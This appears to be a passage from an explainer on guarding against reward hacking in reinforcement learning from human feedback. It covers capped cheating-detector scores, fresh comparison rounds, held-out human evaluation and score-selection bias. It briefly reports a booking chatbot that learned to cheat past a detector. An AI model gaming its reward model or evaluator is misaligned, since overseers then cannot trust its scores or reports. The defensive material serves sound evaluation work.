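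A team can also train a second score to detect a known form of cheating and *set a ceiling* on that score's average. One method proposed in *IR³* (2026) maximises the main reward while applying a penalty that rises automatically when the average cheating score is above the ceiling and falls when it is below. The team therefore does not have to guess a fixed weight for the second score. The ceiling protects only against cheating that the second score can detect, so the system may still learn to cheat in another way, as the booking chatbot did.

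*Fresh comparisons of the system's current outputs* deal with the cause more directly, because they show the reward model the kinds of output it is getting wrong. Gao and colleagues worked out what this could be worth in reinforcement learning. If a team divides the same total drift into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each one,

gain = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

Four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of a single round at the drift where the single round would peak. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the drifts add up. New labels also don't remove ordinary random error. But the need for new labels is well documented. Meta's reward models for AI characters, for instance, were little better than chance on later batches of live chats. If a team can afford only 4,000 comparisons, buying 1,000 before each of four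 rounds is probably better than buying them all at the start. However, Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 suggests keeping the old comparisons in the training data too.

All of these defences can fail without any sign in the training score, so the team also needs an evaluator that was not used in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments together with safety tests and prompts designed to expose weaknesses. A second reward model is cheaper, but it is a poor check if it learned from the same comparisons or belongs to the same model family. Williams and colleagues' results suggest testing on conversations like those used in training, and examining the replies to small groups of users separately. A random sample of 200 conversations would include only about four from a group that makes up 2% of users.

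The team should compare the judges' choices with the score's predictions. If the score predicts a 75% win rate for the new version, and human judges prefer it in 55% of 400 comparisons, the new version is probably still better, but much of its apparent gain comes from the score's errors. Meta's team treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning for the same reason.

If a team uses the measuring score to choose among versions, the chosen version's score will tend to be too high, even if the score was kept out of training. Suppose 20 saved copies of a chatbot are equally good, and the measuring score's error for each copy has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring copy will score 1.9 points too high, on average. The team can still pick a copy this way, but should then estimate its quality from human judgments that haven't been used to choose anything.
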